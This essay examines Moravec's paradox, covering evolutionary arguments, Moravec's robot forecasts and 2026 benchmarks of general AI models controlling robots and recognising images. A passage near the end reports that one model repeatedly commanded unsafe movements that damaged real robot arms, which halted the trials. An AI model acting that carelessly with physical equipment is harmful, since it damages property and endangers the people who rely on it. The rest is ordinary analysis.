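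Octopuses and crows are better evidence because people could have existed without them. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the reasoning with echolocation, the ability to navigate by echoes. If you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours, then learning that Earth has it makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first, because Earth's chance of having echolocation would be 100% rather than 1%.

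That reasoning relies on the self-sampling assumption, which says you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, which favours theories on which more observers exist. Adding it makes it almost impossible to believe that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, regardless of the fossil evidence, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains far more observers. Shulman and Bostrom consider the choice between the two approaches unsettled.

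Another problem is that the first species to reason well may prevent a second one from evolving. People have caused mass extinctions, including those of the other hominids, and are now firmly established as the dominant tool-users. If the first species usually does this, every civilisation will be alone even where reasoning evolves easily. Shulman describes three possibilities in a set of slides. Human intelligence might be fairly easy to evolve from something like an octopus's or a crow's. Evolving it from there might instead be hard. Or the worm-like ancestor might have had a brain that was unusually easy to build on, and if our existence depended on such a brain, we would be bound to find one in our ancestry. Only the second possibility makes reasoning the harder ability to evolve.

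The repeated evolution of eyes is also imperfect evidence. Eyes in all these animals use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share some controlling genes, all inherited from the common ancestor. Nervous systems evolved only once. So each lineage that evolved eyes already had these components, which may have been the hardest part to evolve.

The counting argument is even weaker for hands. Octopus arms, elephant trunks and crows' beaks are all good at handling things, so some dexterity evolved repeatedly. But most people who want a household robot want one that can button a shirt, and only humans can do that well, just as only humans do mathematics.

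### When the time taken says nothing about difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom also quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson that undermines any simple reading of the evolutionary timeline. In it, people try to open five locks by guessing at random. The easiest lock has one dial with ten digits and takes 0.01 hours to open on average. Each extra dial makes a lock ten times harder, so the fifth takes 100 hours. Everyone has one hour to open all five, and we hear only from those who succeed.

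A successful person might report times of roughly 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. We could guess which times belong to the two easiest locks, but the other three are too close to tell apart. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average among the people who succeed, because anyone who took longer would have run out of time.

Earth's habitable period corresponds to the hour in the analogy. A "hard step" in evolution is one that would normally take longer than that period, and we can only be here if every necessary hard step happened early enough. If good eyes and reasoning both required hard steps, we could learn almost nothing about which was harder from how long each took. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the model lets us infer that there has been at most one hard step in the 6 million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees.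 Human reasoning may therefore have required one hard step since the split, or none.

The best defence of Moravec is that eyes and limbs improved gradually. The lock model treats a hard step as a single lucky event, and the timing of *easy* steps does reflect their difficulty. If the 450 million years since the first imaging eyes contained thousands of small improvements, the total time could be some guide to how much refinement took place. But this doesn't support Brooks's claim that reasoning must be simple because it came quickly, since a very hard step could also look quick.

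### Kirsh's reply to Brooks

Culture offers a simpler explanation of how reasoning might have developed quickly without being simple. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), a reply to Brooks, the cognitive scientist Kirsh notes that once people could talk, they could store facts, rules and strategies and pass them on. Culture spreads information much faster than genes do, and Kirsh suggests that this might explain the "shockingly brief time" in which people developed higher mental skills.

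If Kirsh is right, a million years before language and a million years after it aren't comparable amounts of work. Measuring difficulty in years would then make reasoning look easy because it benefited from a faster process. He offers this only as a possibility, and culture also passes on physical skills such as tying knots and making pots. But nobody has to teach a baby to close her hand around a finger, so it's plausible that culture did more for mathematics than for grasping.

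It isn't clear how old reasoning is. Brooks himself wrote in *Intelligence without reason* that human-level intelligence didn't appear suddenly and had precursors throughout our lineage. Narayanan similarly speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that could be learned without the abilities animals developed earlier. He notes that Moravec was praising the reasoning of programs like STRIPS, which work only in narrow settings with fixed rules, and that open-ended reasoning needs common sense. Moravec's figure of 100,000 years for abstract thought might therefore cover only the last stage of a much older ability.

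Physical tasks are just as hard to date. Kirsh used the example of making tea to respond to Brooks's claim that 97% of human activity needs no concepts and runs on control mechanisms we share even with insects. Tea-making doesn't fit that claim well. Before pouring anything, the tea-maker has to work out how many people want some and whether there are enough cups, water and biscuits. When loading the tray, they have to plan for what still has to go on it and how stable it needs to be on the way to the parlour.

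Kirsh thought that even picking something up required more than a set of reflexes. To grasp an unfamiliar object, a person has to judge its centre of mass, where to press on it from opposite sides and what it is probably made of, which is a clue to its weight. A robot that looked up the right grip in a table would need entries for every combination of shape, hardness, smoothness and weight. A gripper tuned to the red streak and shiny circular top of a Coke can would not work on a coffee cup.

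These examples make it hard to say that the abilities needed to fold laundry are 500 million years old and those needed to do research are 100,000, because both tasks combine old abilities with recent ones. An AI that was good at the recent part of housework would have solved some of the problem. The examples don't show that household robots need to reason in words, although Kirsh thought they sometimes would.

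### Searching faster than natural selection

Even if we knew exactly how long natural selection had spent on grasping, we wouldn't know how long engineers would need, because natural selection is an inefficient way to search for a design. Shulman and Bostrom list several reasons in the case of intelligence. A cleverer brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, so selection works against it in animals that will probably die young. A lot of selection goes into arms races between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. A population can also get stuck with a design that is better than every slight variation on it but much worse than something quite different, whereas engineers can notice this and start again.

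Engineers can also skip whole stages of evolution. Robots run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that powers living cells. Engineers can copy biology's good solutions and ignore the rest. Moravec compared artificial intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly long before people managed it. Their example encouraged aircraft designers, but they didn't copy the flapping.

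It would be useful to know how much time this saves. Shulman and Bostrom estimated a worst case in which engineers simply rerun the evolution of nervous systems on a computer:

- The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they allow ten times as many for all animals together.
- Simulating one neuron takes somewhere between 1 and 10¹⁰ operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulation is.
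- Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year of computing multiplies the required speed by 10⁹.

These figures give between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. Shulman and Bostrom put the lower end at 10³¹, which doesn't seem to follow from their inputs, but even that was far beyond the fastest supercomputer of the time, which performed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times faster, so a century at that rate would make them only about 10¹⁵ times faster.

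Shulman and Bostrom expected that avoiding natural selection's inefficiencies would greatly reduce the computation the search needs, but they couldn't say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The size of the original search is also disputed. Moravec, replying to Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, said that natural intelligence had taken no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. These uncertainties make evolutionary time almost useless for predicting how long engineering will take.

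People who think robotics will come after research can reply that these shortcuts help more with reasoning than with movement. Shulman and Bostrom suggest saving effort by evolving software in an artificial environment that rewards abstract thought instead of fast reactions or excellent vision. A program can practise proving theorems using only symbols, but to practise catching a ball it needs the physical world, which animals already had, or a good simulation of it. Shulman and Bostrom think repeating important stages of evolution with real robots might take millions of years because robots can't run faster than real time.

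This is a good reason to expect AI to master research before robotics. It's a weaker reason to expect a long delay between the two, because nobody needs to repeat evolution to train a robot. A simulation in which a robot hand practises picking up a mug has to model the mug and table reasonably accurately, but it can leave out predators, parasites and weather.

The small genome suggests that engineers are looking for something fairly compact, but the search could still be long. The combination to a lock with 30 dials of ten digits each fits on a scrap of paper, but trying all 10³⁰ possibilities at a billion a second would take far longer than the age of the universe.

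But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, opening the lock takes at most 300 tries. Moravec believed that the route to intelligence offered similar signs of partial progress. In his replies to the 1998 commentary, he argued that animals had evolved through small steps that were each useful at the time, so engineers could advance the same way. They could even "cheat by occasionally peeking at the biological answers". He planned to develop robots through a series of products, each of which somebody would pay for.

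### The robots Moravec expected by 2010

Moravec planned these products around how much computing power a robot would have. His estimate of how much it would need came from comparing robot vision programs with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec calculated as follows:

- The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so one image takes 100 million instructions.
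- The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS.

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as much per cubic centimetre as the retina. Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the 1998 commentary, objected that the retina is unusually specialised and highly optimised. Scaling by number of neurons instead of volume would lower the estimate, because the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. But when Sandberg counted signals between groups of neurons in the brain's outer layer, he got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate.

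Moravec thought Deep Blue supported his figure because he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at only one-thirtieth efficiency. He had no independent measurement of that efficiency, so Deep Blue is weak evidence for the figure.

His 2000 essay also compared how quickly computers and brains had grown. Worm-like animals with a few hundred neurons appeared over 570 million years ago, early fish with perhaps 100,000 neurons about 470 million years ago, and amphibians with a few million about 370 million years ago. Computers went from a few hundred bits of memory around 1940 to 100,000 in 1955 and millions by 1965. Large computers grew about as much in a decade as the largest nervous systems had in a hundred million years, and Moravec concluded that engineers were "re-evolving mind (in a fashion)" at ten million times the original speed.

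But the comparison is between memory and neurons, and Moravec acknowledged that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary. A computer with as many bits as a fish has neurons can't necessarily do what a fish can. The ratio also gives strange results when used to estimate difficulty. At ten million to one, the 450 million years since the first imaging eyes become a plausible 45 years of engineering, but the 100,000 years that Moravec allowed for abstract thought become less than four days, and AI researchers have spent decades on it.

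Moravec expected four generations of "universal robots", which owners could program or train for many different jobs:

| Generation | Comparable animal | MIPS | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | Almost any simple chore, by following a program |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | Improving with experience |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | Rehearsing tasks in a simulation |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | Abstract reasoning |

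Moravec thought the first generation of general-purpose robots, each about the size of a person, might arrive by 2010. Before that, he expected small robot vacuum cleaners that would learn their way around a home and return to a dock to recharge. Those vacuums did become popular, but in 2010 nobody was selling a robot that could do nearly every simple chore.

Slow computers can't explain why Moravec's forecast failed. High-end personal computers already ran at about 1,000 MIPS in 2000, so reaching 5,000 took only two or three doublings, and ordinary computers passed that level well before 2010. This holds even if Moravec underestimated how much power a lizard's abilities require. If we use Sandberg's higher estimate and multiply everything by a hundred, the first generation would need 500,000 MIPS, or about nine doublings from 2000. With a doubling every one or two years, computers would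 have reached that level between 2009 and 2018, but nobody was selling such a robot even in 2018.

Moravec's forecast for computers was more accurate. He expected hardware that could match a human brain to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. The Nvidia H100, which Erdil considers about as fast as a brain, performs at least as many operations as Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions a second, although its arithmetic operations aren't quite the same as Moravec's instructions. It also costs far more than $1,000. But a robot company could certainly have bought enough computing power to match a mouse's brain, and that didn't give it the trainable household robot Moravec expected at that level of computing power.

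Hanson saw this possibility in 1998. He pointed out that progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis and speech recognition, but that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to depend on speed. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. If they were right, faster chips alone wouldn't solve those problems. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, said that an intelligent machine needed the proper structure as well as speed.

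Moravec conceded some of this. He still thought computing power limited progress at the time, but he agreed that other obstacles would appear if researchers suddenly got enormously powerful computers. He also expected larger AI systems to need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had done.

Moravec imagined spending a fixed budget on either researchers or computers. With 1,000 researchers, human-level AI would arrive in year 20, when ordinary machines became fast enough. Keeping only ten researchers and giving each a supercomputer would make the hardware fast enough by year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, because many advances depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trials needed and the cost of each.

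The failure of the 2010 forecast removes one reason for optimism, since cheap computing didn't produce capable robots by itself. The failure is equally consistent with Erdil's view that evolution gave the brain better learning algorithms for old skills and with Hanson's suggestion about missing knowledge. A shortage of knowledge, such as how objects behave in the hand, would have little to do with how long ago hands evolved.

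The history of machine vision counts against age as the explanation. Narayanan says that the main ideas behind the breakthrough in object recognition around 2012 had existed since the 1980s, and that the breakthrough came only once researchers started using graphics chips. So for object recognition, Moravec was largely right that computers were too slow. Imaging eyes are about 450 million years old, while primates, with their grasping hands, appeared only after the dinosaurs died out 65 million years ago. If age were a good guide, hands should have been easier than vision. A defender could answer that hands rely on much older systems for touch and limb control, but then it's unclear which date to use.

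## The case that a general AI would learn to operate robots as people do

People often learn to operate unfamiliar machines without knowing how to engineer them. Someone who has never driven an excavator can sit in the cab, try the levers and dig a rough trench by the end of the day. If an AI could learn the way people do, its owners could connect it to a robot's cameras and motors and let it practise. The evolutionary argument and the objections to it both assume that the AI would have to work out how to build the robot's controller, but an AI that learned this way would not need to.

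### A beginner at the controls

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, includes the ability to operate robots in his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that can do by itself the kinds of things ambitious adults do. His examples include founding and running companies, research and development, learning new skills, and "using arbitrary teleoperated robots after very little practice". He doesn't think any such system exists yet, but he expects that a machine could eventually do all this because human brains do it through physical processes.

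If we define AGI this way, it can't arrive long before AI that can control robots. A system that needed ten years of robotics research before it could use a mechanical arm wouldn't count as AGI until that research was done. But the definition doesn't establish whether a researcher-level AI would have the same ability. An AI that did excellent physics but couldn't learn to drive a forklift would fail Byrnes's test and still be a researcher-level AI.

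Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every job a person can do remotely would also have the abilities needed to operate machinery. Doing all of those jobs, from mechanical engineering to animation, would, he says, require real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning (improving through experience on the job). He expects such an AI to learn to operate machinery roughly as a person does, becoming passable within a few hours and proficient within months.

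Some remote jobs already involve physical work, such as flying drones and performing surgery. Binder accepts that someone could define AGI to exclude these jobs, so that it covered programming and paperwork but not operating machines. He thinks such a system is possible in principle but unlikely given how AI is developing.

### How much of the work needs hands?

Binder has also estimated how much physical work there would be for such an AI to do. The estimate is part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series on how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. The first part assumes that advanced AI would fix robots' lack of dexterity, so the growth figures are not evidence that it would. Binder later argued for that assumption by looking at what the workers in such an economy would have to do.

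He chose the work using American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He replaced the human workers in the tables with chips and robots, and found the mix of industries that could reproduce itself fastest. In that mix, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Consumer goods and most services nearly disappear, including the work of waiters, doctors, babysitters and teachers.

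Binder then split the occupations this economy would still need into tasks, using O*NET, an American database of what people do in each job. He weighted each task by the number of people who perform it and sorted the tasks by what a machine would need to take them over.

| What the task needs | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| No body, because the task disappears or a remote worker could do it | Just over half |
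| Control of a machine such as a car or crane | 6% |
| Perception, such as reading an instrument or inspecting a part | 8% |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |

About a third of the labour is manual, and about half of that is factory work. Outdoor work such as construction makes up 32% of the manual labour, and installation, maintenance and repair make up the remaining 18%, or about 6% of all the labour. Binder expects factory work to be the easiest to automate because engineers can redesign the factory to suit the machines. Repairs are the hardest because breakdowns are unpredictable and often happen in cramped places.

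The input-output tables and job descriptions are public data, but much of the rest is Binder's judgement, including which category each task belongs in. He didn't check the construction tasks individually to see whether a machine could do them, and relied on his impression that they are mostly coarse and heavy. He estimates that today's robots, with an AGI in control, could do all but a few percent of the work, but he says this is a guess. He expects the failures to be mainly in work done by feel where the worker can't see, routing cables and other floppy things, and the most dexterous handling.

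The percentages are also a poor guide to whether whole jobs can be automated. An electrician might read a drawing, walk to a cabinet and thread a cable through it. Automating the reading doesn't free the electrician if no machine can thread the cable. Binder replies that people could keep doing whatever machines can't. If one task in twenty still needed a human, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. By the same reasoning, production could grow only about threefold if people had to keep doing the entire manual third, so the increase depends heavily on how much of that third robots could take over.

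The calculation also gives little weight to tasks such as folding laundry and looking after a frail person, because they don't help to build more factories. Binder could therefore be right about industry even if robots remained very bad at housework for years.

### What remote control shows about a robot's body

Even a clever operator can't do much with an inadequate robot, so a robot's failure may be due to its hardware or its controller. Teleoperation helps separate these problems by putting a person, whose competence everyone accepts, in control. If a person can load a dishwasher through a robot, its arms, grippers and cameras are good enough for that task, and whatever the robot lacks when it works alone must be in its policy.

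By this test, robot bodies have been good enough for some skilled work for decades. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. He also cites a recent *Wall Street Journal* test of NEO, a humanoid robot made by 1X. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset used it to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry.

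Failure is harder to interpret. If an operator keeps dropping a glass, the robot's gripper may be too weak or too slippery. The interface may also be at fault, since a headset might give a poor sense of depth and most controls don't let the operator feel the glass. Or the video may arrive too late for the operator to react when the glass slips. Better software could help with the interface and the delay without any change to the robot. So a robot's body can do at least as much as people manage to do through it.

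A successful teleoperated demonstration shows only that the robot's body can do the job once, at the operator's speed. The robots in these demonstrations are slow and clumsy, and a video doesn't show how often they break down. Binder also noticed that the large collections of teleoperated recordings show few robots using tools or applying much force. He wasn't sure whether the robots couldn't do these things or the researchers hadn't tried.

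### What the operator brings to the job

People who accept the evolutionary argument have a strong answer. The person in the headset is new to the robot but has spent decades reaching for things. When a robot copies its operator's arm movements, the operator reaches for the bottle much as they would in their own kitchen, and spends most of the few hours of practice learning how the robot's arms differ from theirs. The operator supplies the sensorimotor skill that the robot lacks. People's quick progress might then illustrate Moravec's point by showing how much a person can do with abilities that an AI wouldn't inherit.

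The answer is weaker when the controls look nothing like a body. An excavator driver pulls levers, and people didn't evolve reflexes for that. But the driver still relies on a lifetime of judging distances and knowing roughly what a heavy load will do when it swings.

Learning to drive raises the same issue. A teenager needs a few dozen hours of practice, while self-driving systems train on far more driving than anyone could do in a lifetime. Byrnes accepts that the teenager has already had about 17 years of experience with the physical world, but says this doesn't fully explain the difference. Nobody knows of a general learning algorithm that could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. He thinks self-driving companies would have used such an algorithm if there were one, because it would have been much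 easier than what they did.

Byrnes takes this as evidence that AGI hasn't arrived. It also weakens the operator argument when applied to researcher-level AI. If nobody knows how to build a machine that learns as people do, the first AI to do excellent research may work differently and may not learn new controls as easily as a person does.

A human operator's advantage could come mostly from practice or mostly from inheritance, and the difference matters for an AI. An AI could get practice from simulators, recordings and fleets of robots. It would have to get the inherited structure some other way, although that structure must be compact enough to fit in a genome. People's speed at operating robots doesn't show which source matters more, because every human operator has had both.

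### Does a researcher need these abilities?

The abilities on Binder's list aren't equally necessary for research. Spatial reasoning and physical prediction come closest to being necessary for an AI that designs machines, since an engineer who can't foresee that a bracket will block a door will do the job poorly. A mathematician could do without most of these abilities, and even an engineer can work out such problems slowly with a diagram and a calculator.

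Real-time control seems the easiest ability for an AI researcher to do without, since work such as a proof can wait overnight. A robot, however, has only about 0.4 seconds to catch a cup that rolls off a table. Binder recognises that large models are too slow to run the fast part of a dexterous task. He suggests that they could direct a smaller, quicker policy, such as a vision-language-action model, or that a future model might think so much faster than a person that speed would no longer be a problem. The first solution brings back some of the engineering that the operator argument was supposed to avoid, because somebody has to build the quicker policy.

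Continual learning is probably the ability that research and machine operation most have in common. A scientist who forgot every failed experiment would make little progress. But a researcher can write down many of those lessons, while the feel of a stiff valve is hard to describe in writing.

So an AI could be a good researcher and still lack something an operator needs. The argument is much stronger for an AI that can do *every* remote job, as Binder assumes, than for one that can do research.

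### General models at the controls

Language models can be used to test the answer about human operators, because they have no body and did not evolve to use one. Until recently they were poor operators. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the high-level decisions involved in running a robot, not low-level control. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models struggled most with planning movements in several steps and with social understanding. Extra training in reasoning about the physical world didn't raise their scores.

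During 2026, researchers began letting general models choose a robot's movements themselves. The model receives camera images and outputs a position and angle for the gripper. Conventional software then calculates the joint angles and moves the arm, and the model receives new images. An excavator driver works in a similar way, without controlling each hydraulic valve separately. Because conventional software handles the fastest part of motor control, good results wouldn't show that the model could do everything a human arm and spinal cord do.

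Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, gave nine models control of the same two-armed robot. The six tasks included stacking bowls, putting the cap on a pen and standing bottles upright. Each model had 20 attempts at each task, with up to 40 actions per attempt, and received partial credit for completing some of the steps. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 48.4%, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Complete successes were fairly rare.

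The models usually chose the right next step, and their problems were mostly physical. The two weakest at grasping closed the gripper on nothing about 60% of the time, compared with 32 to 39% for several of the stronger models. The stronger models mostly lost points through accidents they couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table or squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. Nearly all the models failed to stand up the bottles. Only 6 of 180 attempts got even one upright, though the arms had to stretch almost to their limit to reach them.

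The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether it was holding a bowl or nothing. The stronger models had learned to test their grip by trying to lift, while the weaker ones often misread the sensor and wasted actions letting go of bowls they already held. All five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, and none of the other four managed more than 25%.

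Leet and colleagues calculated that the best score was doubling every 54 days between July and October 2026. That trend can't last, because one more doubling would take the score to almost 100%. The scoring also has a weakness, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged every attempt from the camera footage, including its own. Someone limited to 40 typed positions might also fumble the pen lid, but the researchers didn't have a person use the same controls, so we can't tell how much of the models' clumsiness is due to the interface.

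Other experiments suggest that a model's performance depends strongly on how researchers connect it to the robot. *JustRUA* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which this was true of Claude models. Leet and colleagues describe an experiment by Jia and colleagues that let Astra write short programs as well as choose positions. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight versions of tasks that included assembling parts, throwing at a target and folding a towel. But an attempt could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

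*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at where Astra fails. On real robots, without demonstrations, Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts. It picked things up and put them down reliably but failed some of the more constrained tasks every time. It also completed 11.1% of a set of simulated tasks designed to be easy to understand but to require precise alignment, or moving and turning an object at the same time. In three examples, its distance estimates were off by two to four centimetres on average, accurate enough to find a mug but not to thread a needle. In a separate test of tasks that depend on contact, giving it force readings as text raised its success rate from 14% to 50%.

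Moravec would have predicted that the models would understand the task before they could carry it out neatly. But the evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect general models to become better operators so quickly. *VIA* (2026) connected unmodified coding agents to robots, and the success rate rose from 38% to 73% to 100% across three OpenAI models of increasing ability. The models received no robot training in these experiments, although OpenAI's own training data may have included some. Whatever made the models better in general also seems to have made them better at handling objects.

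Some evidence also suggests that they can pick up a task quickly. Zhou and colleagues gave Astra five difficult simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each. It succeeded in 64% of attempts with no help and in 86% after receiving images, written steps and recorded movements from a similar scene. When it had to put a mug in a microwave and close the door without help, it kept trying to grasp the mug from above, and the microwave door got in the arm's way. After the demonstration, it changed the angle of the arm and completed the task. Pictures alone didn't help, and showing only the first and last images lowered the success rate to 46%. In the *VIA* experiments, a written list of example positions raised one agent's success rate from 62% to 76%.

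The model learns from instruction within a single session. Its weights don't change, so someone has to supply the demonstration again for the next job. These experiments didn't test the separate ability to improve over months of practice, as human operators do.

The models are also still very slow. In the experiments by Leet and colleagues, the fastest version of Astra took 1.1 minutes and cost $4.51 per completed step. Gemini 4 Argon completed only about seven steps an hour, and sometimes an arm overheated from holding itself up while the model was processing. Speed is improving too. The best rate rose from 12 steps an hour in July to 54 in September, but that is still far too slow to catch a slipping glass.

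Astra was also careless in controlling real robot arms. Zhang and colleagues, whose work Leet and colleagues also summarise, found that it beat all 40 published robot policies on a set of simulated tasks. When they moved to real arms, they stopped after 33 recorded trials because Astra kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

A model that is too slow or clumsy to move a robot well can still write or train a faster policy to control it. In the Anthropic study, which covered manipulation, balancing and walking in simulation, the models were more reliable when they did this than when they chose each movement themselves.

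## Whether vision and locomotion have escaped the paradox

Researchers were training fast policies for walking robots years before language models could do it for them, and they taught machines to recognise objects in a similar way. Moravec said computers couldn't match a one-year-old in perception and mobility. These skills are about as old as any that animals have, so if the evolutionary argument holds for any skill, it should hold for these.

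### What changed in machine vision around 2012

Until about 2012, most object-recognition programs relied on features that researchers designed by hand, such as particular patterns of edges. A deep network learns its own features. It passes the pixels of a photograph through a series of layers, each of which combines its inputs using adjustable numbers, and the last layer gives every possible label a score. During training, a procedure compares the scores with the correct label and changes these numbers slightly so that the correct label would score higher next time.

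This takes many labelled photographs and a huge amount of simple arithmetic. The photographs came from ImageNet, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes as over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, all labelled by hand. The arithmetic became practical when researchers started using graphics processors, chips built for drawing video games, which can do thousands of multiplications at once.

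From 2010, research groups competed every year on a part of ImageNet with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could make five guesses about each test photograph, and it made an error if none of them was right. The textbook gives these winning results:

| Year | Winner | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A program using hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a deep network | 16.4% |
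| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Some of the categories changed in the early years, but *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) argues that the results are comparable because the size of the task stayed the same. The organisers ended this part of the competition after 2017.

A trained person got 5.1% wrong on a sample of 1,500 images. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a program that got 4.94% wrong and claimed it was the first published result to beat human performance. That lead was too small to mean much, because the person made only about 77 mistakes, so chance alone could easily shift the rate by half a percentage point. ResNet's result later that year was more convincing.

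But *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warns that this doesn't make machines better than people at recognising objects in general. People lost points mainly because they confused similar categories, such as the 120 kinds of dog, or didn't realise that a category was on the list. Humans didn't evolve to name dog breeds, so the competition tested recent knowledge as well as the much older skill of recognising objects.

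Narayanan says in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that people used to cite vision as an example of the paradox but have since stopped. He also notes that the main ideas behind deep learning were older than *Mind Children*. But the labelled photographs and fast chips didn't exist yet in 1988, so a brilliant researcher then probably couldn't have solved object recognition just by thinking harder.

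### What machines still fail to see

Naming the main object in a photograph is a small part of seeing. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models on 55 sets of visual problems and compared them with people where earlier researchers had published human scores. GPT-6 Astra did best on everything in this table except video, where Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was slightly ahead.

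| Task | Best model (out of 100) | People (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Understanding video | 75.6 | 82.6 |
| Reasoning about driving scenes | 80.8 | 88.1 |
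| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

The amount of training data explains the results for reading and microscopy better than the evolutionary argument does. The internet is full of documents and charts but presumably has far fewer expertly labelled slides of cells. The evolutionary argument partly fits the results, since machines read as well as people do, and writing is a recent invention, while machines are still behind at the much older skills of recognising things and judging where they are. But the biggest gap is in microscopy, which is only a few centuries old. Rasheed and colleagues preferred tests that the models hadn't yet mastered, so a random sample of visual tasks would probably show smaller gaps.

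The spatial gaps matter most for a robot. Astra's errors in estimating depth were about 1.4 times as large as those of a program built for that purpose, and the best general model's errors in reconstructing 3D scenes were 2.3 times as large. But a robot, unlike an animal, can be built with the specialised program, or with an added laser sensor that measures distances directly.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 388 puzzles based on what young children can do, such as finding a shape's shadow or following a tangled line to its end. In January 2026 the best model scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults, and was about 20 points behind six-year-olds in a pilot study. It was especially bad at following lines, scoring 13.2% compared with 89.5% for adults. The models tended to lose track of a line where it crossed another.

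Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) suspected that models fail at visual tasks that require looking more than once. A person tracing a rope through a knot keeps looking back to check where they are, whereas a model converts the whole image into numbers once and then reasons about those. Their test, described in *An Exam for Active Observers*, had 17 kinds of task, including tracing ropes and counting patches of grassland in an aerial photo. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5% despite being one of the strongest models at reasoning and coding.

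When Zhang and colleagues let coding agents write their own image-processing programs, the scores rose to between 24.7% and 50.6%. The agents often missed their programs' errors, because spotting them required the same careful looking as answering the questions. The test had only 85 questions, and GPT-6 Astra was released too late to be included.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did test Astra. It has 2,876 questions, and includes only those that three people answered correctly. Astra had the best score, but that was only 65.6%, even though a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. It scored 27.5% on counting questions.

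Yet Rasheed and colleagues had measured the same model at 82.7% on counting. The scores probably differ mainly because Su and colleagues removed questions that were already easy for models, which is a small-scale example of the selection Narayanan complained about. The test shows that models make mistakes no adult would make, but it can't show how often a robot would run into such cases.

Some of the mistakes happen because a model can't use information it has received from the image. A model divides an image into patches and converts them into visual tokens, lists of numbers that its language component can process. In *ResVision*, the AllSpark Team (2026) gave a model pictures of 6 to 20 objects in a row that covered ten tokens. The model counted correctly at least 93% of the time when there were fewer than ten objects, 26.7% of the time when there were exactly ten, or one per token, and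 never when there were more. A simple statistical program trained on the same tokens recovered the right number every time, so the tokens did contain the information needed to count the objects.

That experiment used artificial images and only one model. Still, it suggests that some failures come from how engineers connect a system's parts, which they can change without knowing how eyes evolved. Resizing the images and showing each close-up next to the full picture raised four models' average scores by 3.4 to 4.9 points without retraining. The gain is modest, so the connections don't explain all the failures.

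Such gaps have also been closing quickly. By June 2026 the leading score on the children's puzzles was 68.5%, according to the *BabyVision* page on the tracking site LLM Stats. That month, no model could beat adults in their twenties and thirties at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones, but *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that two newer models did in July.

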